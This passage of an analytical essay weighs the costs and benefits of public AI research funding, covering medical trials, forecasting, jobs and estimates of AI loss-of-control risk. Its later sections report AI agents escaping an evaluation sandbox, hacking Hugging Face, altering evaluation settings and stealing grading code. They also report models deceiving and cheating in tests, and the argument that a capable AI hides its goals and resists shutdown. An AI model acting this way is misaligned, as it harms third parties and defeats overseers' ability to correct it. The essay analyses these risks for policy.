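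By the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, was worried that AI research wasn't delivering what it had promised, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician who did not work on AI, to review the field. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* explains that this was meant to help the council decide on funding requests. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill

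presented his review as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

Lighthill thought programs that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones, because the number of possibilities to check grows explosively. Britain cut its support for AI after his report came out in 1973, and many people have blamed the report for the "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest. The report's independence is in doubt, because *What is science for?* presents evidence that the council steered its direction at the start. The paper also traces Lighthill's criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems.

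The report is reasonable evidence that public AI research had produced little of practical use by 1973, but weaker evidence that the research was a bad investment. Hinton was a doctoral student at Edinburgh, one of the main centres under review, and later left for the United States after failing to find funding in Britain. Funders who required practical results soon would have rejected his work for decades.

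Long delays lower the return, however. By Jones and Summers's method, a 40-year wait multiplies the benefit by e^(−0.05 × 40), or about 0.14, which reduces the return from $13.30 per dollar to $1.80. That still exceeds the research cost, but it leaves little margin for other losses.

Private spending is a stronger reason to doubt that past averages apply. The case for public research depends on firms investing too little on their own. Federal research spending has fallen from more than 1.8% of national income in the mid-1960s to about 0.75% now, while the stock of business research has grown from around 1% of national income just after the war to almost 15%. In AI, companies outspend governments many times over, so the case for subsidy is hard to apply to frontier models. Firms are racing to build them, and some of their spending may only take customers from one another or duplicate a rival's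 work.

The argument still holds where firms can't expect to profit. A new theory of why neural networks learn, a public collection of clean scientific data or a flood warning system for a poor region may have large benefits but no obvious buyer. Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates probably fit programmes like these best, because the programmes resemble the research whose returns they measured. But Fieldhouse and Mertens write that the postwar returns "may well differ going forward", and other economists have found that research effort now produces less growth than it used to.

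### What the growth record leaves out

All of these estimates come from a period without an existential catastrophe. Jones and Summers can count every spillover that changed national income, including the harmful ones, but not a danger that never came about. Growth figures can only be collected if civilisation survives, so they would look the same today whether research in the 1960s had carried a 2% chance of ending civilisation or no chance at all.

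The productivity data can omit large risks, as the example of nuclear physics shows. They include the benefits of nuclear power and medical isotopes. But they leave out the risk, present for several decades, of a nuclear war that could have destroyed most of the economy, because the war did not happen. The example is especially relevant to Genesis because its supporters have compared it to the Manhattan Project.

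If the whole $5 billion for Genesis were new money and returned $7.43 per dollar, the net benefit would be about $32 billion. By a rough calculation using the usual value of a statistical life, the programme would still do more harm than good if it raised the chance that everyone in the United States dies by more than about 1 in 100,000. If it lowered that chance by the same amount, it would be worth roughly twice as much as the economic estimates suggest.

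## The benefits measured so far

Public research has repaid its cost several times over, on average across many fields. Researchers have now measured some of the benefits of machine learning in screening clinics, laboratories and software firms. The evidence is best for narrow systems. General models have produced more surprising scores, but mostly in tests that did not involve treating patients or finishing products. This difference matters for funding because a government could pay for narrow systems without helping to build frontier models.

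### Screening for cancer

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this routine or to a version in which software scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the images with low or medium scores, and two read those with high scores. The Swedish government paid part of the cost.

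*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), reports that radiologists using AI software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual routine, and did 44% less reading. False alarms were no more common.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result met the trial's target because the researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher. It makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely but does not establish a decrease. Lund University's *AI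 support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases", while an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the difference nonsignificant.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose significantly, from 74% without the software to about 80% with it (6.4/(6.4 + 1.55)). But sensitivity also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have caused symptoms (overdiagnosis). The software group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening and only about 0.2 fewer found between screenings. If the two groups were otherwise alike, most of the extra cancers would have been found at a later screening or never. The expert panel thinks the benefit is genuine because most of the extra tumours were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Such tumours could be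 dangerous cancers caught early, but they could also be slow-growing ones that might have stayed harmless. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so the most certain benefit it found is the saving in radiologists' time.

Sánchez also reviews a randomised trial of software that points out growths during colonoscopy. Among the trial's 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of those examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it. Most of the additional adenomas were small, and the researchers did not measure how many cancers this prevented. Using the software may also weaken doctors' skills. In another study, doctors who had routinely used such software found adenomas in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. That study compared two periods without randomisation,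 so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

All of this software is narrow. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the MASAI program as a neural network for mammograms. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 mammograms, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity*. The program can't read a blood test or write a letter, and it does little to bring superintelligence closer.

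Narrow software can also fail. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Given a patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the program rated the first as higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Diagnosis with general models

A mammogram program is limited to one question about one kind of image. General models have improved quickly at more open-ended diagnostic work, such as deciding what to ask a patient with a fever and a strange rash.

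In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work together like a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the research, describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or AI system asks questions and orders tests, receives the results from a separate language model, and then gives a final diagnosis.

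MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

The comparison favours the AI system in some ways. The physicians were generalists working alone, while real patients with such puzzling cases usually see specialists or a team. Every encounter was simulated, so the study can't show whether anyone would have recovered sooner. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI's announcement, uses "superintelligence" for a goal within medicine alone.

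Most of MAI-DxO's score came from the general model inside it. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short prompt, and Microsoft's system added about four points (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*). It also cut the estimated cost of a case by roughly $3,000, from about $8,400 with GPT-5 alone. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker Google model, MAI-DxO raised accuracy from 46.4% to almost 69%, still well below GPT-5 alone.

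In a separate study using real cases, an AI model diagnosed patients more accurately than a large group of physicians, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But the model worked from text alone, while a doctor at the bedside also has to notice how a patient looks and sounds.

An accurate model doesn't automatically make the doctor using it more accurate. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors evidently didn't make full use of its answers. Training or experience may matter, since *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) does report an improvement among students.

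The best evidence on patients comes from Kenya, where clinical officers with three years of training provide much of the primary care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 officers in 16 clinics to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures over the next 14 days.

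Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjustment for this and for differences between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit, but expert reviewers found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of officers who had the model. Using the model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so the model may pay for itself even if its effect on health is small.

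The small effect may be related to how clinicians treat the advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used such a tool in 2024. They found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, and more than half of these ended up in the final notes. In 8.0% of encounters, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that the tool helped remove completely.

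Google has also tried a medical chatbot, AMIE, on 98 real patients at one hospital. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, although they corrected or added to as many as six, according to *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026). With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be about 3%. Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), is optimistic given that the study had no comparison group.

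The possible benefit is still large. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year. Preventing even 1% of these cases would spare nearly 8,000 people a year.

### Proteins, weather and new discoveries

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicted protein shapes in a blind contest with a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. DeepMind and a European public research institute later released more than 200 million predicted shapes for free. Knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards a medicine, and a drug that fits the protein may still fail in patients.

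Weather forecasting is easier to value because forecasters can check every prediction within days. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, trained GraphCast on about four decades of weather records. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which governments fund, began running its own machine learning model alongside its physics-based one. These models still rely on the older methods for much of their training data and for the description of current weather from which they start.

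AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast are narrow systems, and both depended on public data. AlphaFold 2 learned from proteins that scientists, many of them on government grants, had spent decades measuring, and GraphCast learned from the same European centre's weather records. A government that wants more benefits of this kind could pay for better data as well as better algorithms.

The mathematical results of 2026 needed frontier models. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, AI systems worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his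 unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

A similar dispute followed a result in biology. Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations.

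The size of the benefit depends partly on who deserves credit. The AI agents brought the discovery of the enzyme system forward by a few months if a team in Copenhagen was about to publish the same system, but perhaps by decades if nobody else was close. The practical value is uncertain in either case, because nobody knew by early October what the enzymes do, and a proof about infinite speeds doesn't by itself improve aircraft design.

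### What programmers produce

General models have changed daily work most in software, where firms record nearly every step of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. But developers who have to meet a target can split their work into smaller pieces, so the amount of useful software may not have doubled.

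Studies that track code through to release and use find smaller gains. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes this as a gap between what workers produce and what reaches users.

A simple model shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose coding is a share s of the work behind a release, AI multiplies the speed of coding by k, and everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by a factor of

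1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k).

A 180% increase means k = 2.8, which fits a 30% rise in releases if coding is a little over a third of the work (s of about 0.36). With that share, releases would rise by only 56% even if coding took no time, unless AI also sped up planning, testing and review. This is only an illustration, because 180% is the top of a range.

Code review appears to be one of the slow steps. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined 300 million work records from 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, they could compare the change at each adopter with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted. After coding agents arrived, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. According to an AI-generated summary of the study, Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending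 It Back* (2026), the amount of code rose by about 30%, with no significant rise in completed tasks. The summary adds that some firms may have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would also slow reviews.

The same bottleneck explains why large gains on particular tasks can add little to a whole economy's output. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take over tasks worth about 4.6% of national output and cut their cost by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. He made this forecast before coding agents were widely used, and both inputs now look low. If AI took over tasks worth 20% of output and cut their cost by 30%, the gain would be 6%. Neither productivity figure includes new discoveries, which could matter more than cheaper routine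 work.

### Young people's jobs

AI may also be making it harder for young people to start a career. In the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, 2026).

In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to generative AI than in others since late 2022, but total employment in the exposed occupations has not noticeably fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). This would happen if firms kept their existing staff and hired fewer beginners.

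Canada's statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and young people's hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). A weak economy could hurt beginners in every occupation, but it would not so easily explain why exposed occupations did worse in France. AI therefore probably accounts for some of the decline, though nobody has shown how much.

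If a job disappears but the work still gets done, national output doesn't fall, but the person who would have held the job loses income and training. The country may also have fewer experienced workers in ten years. Office work and programming are exposed mainly because language models can do parts of them, so most of this harm comes from general models, while a program that reads mammograms has little effect on a graduate looking for a first office job.

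### How much narrow systems could supply

Sorting the benefits by the kind of system shows that narrow ones account for much of what researchers have measured in real use.

| Benefit | System | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening | Narrow | Fewer deaths |
| Protein structures | Narrow | How many more medicines will work |
| Weather forecasts | Narrow | The value of the added accuracy |
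| Difficult diagnoses | General | Better results for patients |
| Advice in clinics | General | Fewer treatment failures |
| Mathematical proofs | Frontier | Practical uses |
| Programming | General | More software that people want |

The cost of forgoing frontier models is only the benefit that narrow systems can't replace. Suppose AI would bring the United States $10 billion a year in benefits with frontier models and $7 billion with narrow systems alone. Giving up frontier models would then cost $3 billion a year. At the usual value of a statistical life, that benefit would justify a yearly risk of a little under one in a million that everyone in the country dies. Attributing the full $10 billion to frontier models would make more than three times as much risk seem justified.

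If development of general models stopped tomorrow, Kenyan clinics could keep using the ones that already exist. The benefit of building stronger models is therefore whatever they add, which varies by task. With GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, MAI-DxO scored nearly 87% on the hard cases, about four points more than with GPT-5. That gain is modest, but in mathematics the newest models proved theorems that earlier ones could not.

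The case for relying on narrow systems is weaker if general models keep overtaking them. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. With well-designed prompts and no extra medical training, it scored 90.2%, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had adapted for medicine. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports similar limits in the Kenyan clinics' earlier software, which followed fixed rules. It helped staff keep to particular guidelines but could not cope with the variety of patients.

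Some narrow systems may also be close to their limit. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammogram program in Norway. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version, but both gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers. Several competing programs have almost the same overall accuracy, so there may be little left to gain from the images alone.

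Specialisation still helps in some cases. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports that an agent Google designed for personal health questions did better than its general Gemini model, although 17% of the agent's summaries had safety gaps. But such an agent has to understand ordinary language and a wide range of complaints, so it is much closer to a general model than to a mammogram program. MAI-DxO is specialised too, and it depends on the models Microsoft puts inside it.

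For now, narrow systems are a good substitute where the task stays the same and past examples are plentiful, as in reading scans, predicting protein structures and forecasting the weather, but a poor one in open-ended work such as diagnosis, programming and mathematics.

The evidence also favours narrow systems partly because they are older. The MASAI trial enrolled its first patients in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. Nobody could have completed a trial that long on a model released this year, and developers will probably replace that model several times before anyone does.

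## How likely loss of control is and how to act on uncertain estimates

Frontier models can do things narrow systems can't, but they are also the most likely to lead to loss of control. Past data can't show how likely that is, because no AI system has yet permanently escaped human control. Most estimates are based on an argument about how it could happen and on the judgment of researchers and forecasters, though the behaviour of today's weaker systems also provides some evidence.

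### The argument step by step

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out the usual argument before disputing its conclusion. It has four steps.

1. *Capability grows.* Companies and governments want AI agents that can carry out whole projects, and in time these agents outperform people at nearly everything.
2. *The goals are wrong.* Developers can't describe every situation an agent will meet, so they may specify its goal badly. Even if they specify it well, training may instil a different goal that earned the same marks, as it did in the coin experiment.
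3. *Correction fails.* Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown. A capable agent with the wrong goal therefore has a reason to hide it, gather resources and resist people who try to stop it.
4. *The damage is permanent.* People die out, or survive with no way to regain control.

Researchers call the idea behind step 3 *instrumental convergence*. It doesn't require an AI system to dislike anyone. In Thompson's example, a system that cleans a factory will do better if it can amass supplies, whoever owns them.

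A critic can reject any of the steps. The most developed objections to step 1, discussed below, concern the speed of progress. A critic of step 2 can point out that today's models learn from human writing and usually understand what a user means, so the fear that a machine will follow instructions too literally, with disastrous results, may be outdated.

The ability to switch a system off weakens step 3 only if people notice that something is wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes scientists whose AI agents produced results faster than the scientists could review them. This was an inconvenience in their fields, but in AI development it could leave developers unable to understand the current state of their own technology. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that people mostly give control away rather than have an AI system take it. If so, they could stop giving it away, but competition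 puts whoever stops first at a disadvantage.

Thompson rejects step 4. Imagine a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc that people own. If people can punish theft, for example by cutting off the superintelligence's electricity, it does better by trading. If they are too weak to punish it but can move to a rival system's territory, robbing them leaves it fewer people to take from next year. Even if people cannot leave, a patient superintelligence gains by leaving them enough to keep working. Suppose it could seize $100 of goods once, after which production stops, or take $30 every year starting now. If it values next year's goods at β times this year's, the yearly takings are worth 30/(1 − β), which is more than 100 when β exceeds 0.7. A less patient system, with β below 0.7, would seize everything at once.

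This argument works only if people produce something the superintelligence couldn't get with fewer resources without them. A system with good mining robots might prefer to use the land and energy itself. Even if people survived, living under a machine autocrat that nobody could remove would still be loss of control. It could also count as an existential catastrophe, since humanity's prospects would be permanently worse. Thompson's model is therefore a better reason to lower estimates of how likely extinction is than estimates of how likely loss of control is.

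*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, informally called "p(doom)", as the product of the probabilities of four steps. If those probabilities are 80%, 40%, 30% and 50%, the result is 4.8%. Someone who considers each step half as likely gets 0.3%, so moderate disagreement at each step can produce a sixteenfold disagreement about the result.

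Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make a danger look smaller than it is. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. For example, people are more likely to fail at correcting a superintelligence with the wrong goals than at correcting today's chatbots. Splitting an argument into many steps has a similar effect, since ten steps at 70% each multiply to less than 3%.

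### What researchers and forecasters believe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest published survey, which questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The survey, conducted in autumn 2023, put three versions of the question about extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", to different groups.

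| What might cause it | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. The median would still be 5% if the highest answer were 99%. The mean is therefore usually the better choice for an expected value calculation, if there is no reason to trust some respondents more than others.

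About 68% of these researchers thought good results from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The typical respondent also doubted part of the argument for loss of control. Respondents estimated how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043, and the median estimate was below 50% only for taking actions to gain power.

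The wording of the question affected the answers. The median probability for a catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI was twice the median for one caused by AI advances in general, even though the first is a case of the second and can't be more probable. This is perhaps because naming a cause makes the result easier to imagine. Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of timing. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also describe an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. Graduates who saw examples of the odds of rare events gave much lower estimates.

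*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the team behind that experiment. It brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Both figures are lower than the survey's partly because the tournament asked only about extinction, while the survey also included permanent disempowerment.

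Survey results also depend on who responds. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took the survey, and those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. Thinking about the risk may raise people's estimates, or people who are already worried may think about it more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Some low estimates therefore deserve less weight than the respondent's job title suggests, because they come from experts who haven't encountered the arguments for concern, let alone rejected them.

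Selection can also push estimates up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a talk at Harvard gave a median of about 50% on a question adapted from Grace and colleagues' survey. People who attend a talk on AI extinction are unlikely to be typical, and the question was also about "unimpeded" AI development.

Other recent figures fall between these extremes. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gave the survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Almost all named loss of control as the most likely cause. Because the models learned from human writing,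 including writing about surveys like this one, their agreement adds little independent evidence.

Some specialists are now more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop training with human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Journalists seek out people with striking views, so such quotations are weak evidence of what the average researcher thinks. A survey covered in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) is better evidence of a wider change.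 More than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, about 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster, though the two surveys asked different questions.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to use the result, but we can now check some shorter-term forecasts of AI progress by the same kinds of people. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events that the leaders expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

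The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Less than two years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion that July.

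Some forecasts were accurate, and others were too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for several tests were close to the actual results. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model reached 40.7%. On a cybersecurity test, though, their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to 75%. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on national output or employment.

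These errors matter mainly for step 1 of the argument. Suppose a superforecaster arrived at 0.38% by giving superintelligence a 20% chance of existing this century, and now thinks 80% is more realistic. If nothing else changes, the estimate rises fourfold to about 1.5%, still well below the researchers' median of 5%. To reach 5%, the forecaster would also have to become more pessimistic about goals, correction or permanence. Fast progress in mathematics is only an indirect reason to do so, because safety researchers have less time to solve their problems if superintelligence comes sooner.

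### What AI systems did in 2026

Much of the early evidence of dangerous behaviour came from staged tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes some set in fictional companies, where researchers invented the people and the pressures on the model. It also notes that frontier models have since crossed the boundaries of tests and affected real systems.

The most serious case happened in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation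 scored them. Five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

The incident fits steps 2 and 3 of the argument quite well. The agents apparently prioritized the score over the purpose of the test, and the barriers meant to contain them failed. But control broke down only temporarily. People found out what had happened, brought in investigators and could still retrain or withdraw the models.

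Two months later, OpenAI shelved an unreleased model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the model had been more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This supports those who expect correction to work, but it also shows how much currently depends on a company choosing to delay its own product.

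OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In 25 scenarios run by the security company Gray Swan, it cheated in 0.8% of attempts, the lowest rate in the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate is nearly 80 times Astra's, though all these models are fairly capable, which suggests that developers have considerable influence over this behaviour. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) supports this. It scored 13 frontier models for warning signs of loss of control and found differences that capability alone didn't explain. Further training and monitoring aimed at each model's weaknesses lowered the scores.

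A low rate can still mean many incidents. A model that cheats in 0.8% of attempts will do so 8,000 times in a million. A model may also behave better in a test than in ordinary use if it can tell the two apart.

None of these systems is a superintelligence, so it is hard to know how much the evidence should change an estimate. Bayes' rule gives a way to think about it. Suppose someone starts at 5% and believes that an incident like the July break-in is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The new estimate is

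(0.05 × 2) ÷ (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 9.5%.

If the incident is equally likely in both worlds, the estimate stays at 5%. A sceptic can reasonably say that every new technology has accidents and that this one led to better safeguards. But according to *Who Can Say No?*, a United Nations scientific panel has warned that preventing an incident now gives no assurance that people could control more capable systems. The argument for catastrophe is about systems that could reliably stop people from correcting them, which today's agents can't do.

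### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the broadest sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades, because new methods have to become products, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and work. In fields where mistakes can kill, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

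Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A system can do large-scale harm only if it has the power to act, and people decide how much power to give it. AI tools can also improve people's own abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better at forecasting or persuasion than trained people using simple software.

They then argue that control doesn't depend on getting a system's goals right. Engineers already use limited permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic shut-offs to manage unreliable components. A company wouldn't put an AI system in charge of a factory until it had worked reliably at smaller jobs, and one that took orders absurdly literally would fail long before then. On this view, deception is an engineering problem that developers can find and fix with better tests.

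The evidence on adoption supports them. As discussed in earlier sections, AI raised coding activity far more than it raised software releases, and doctors with access to GPT-4 did little better than doctors without it. Fast progress in mathematics doesn't refute their account, because they distinguish what a model can do from how society uses it.

Their view of control is harder to accept as it stands. The July agents didn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt them, since the evaluation already gave them computers to run on. AI research also takes place inside the companies that build the models, where few of the usual barriers to adoption apply. A company under competitive pressure may give a system more power before it has good evidence that the system is reliable. And a system that behaves well at small jobs may behave differently when it has more to gain from disobeying.

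### Whether an intelligence explosion is likely

Many accounts of sudden loss of control assume an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do so faster, and superintelligence arrives before anyone can react. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024).

Thorstad's main objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion is that good ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Any part of the process that AI can't speed up, such as building a chip factory, also becomes a bottleneck, and energy and materials set physical limits. Performance also improves more slowly than computing power grows. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing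 has produced roughly linear improvement. Thorstad adds that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders have offered little.

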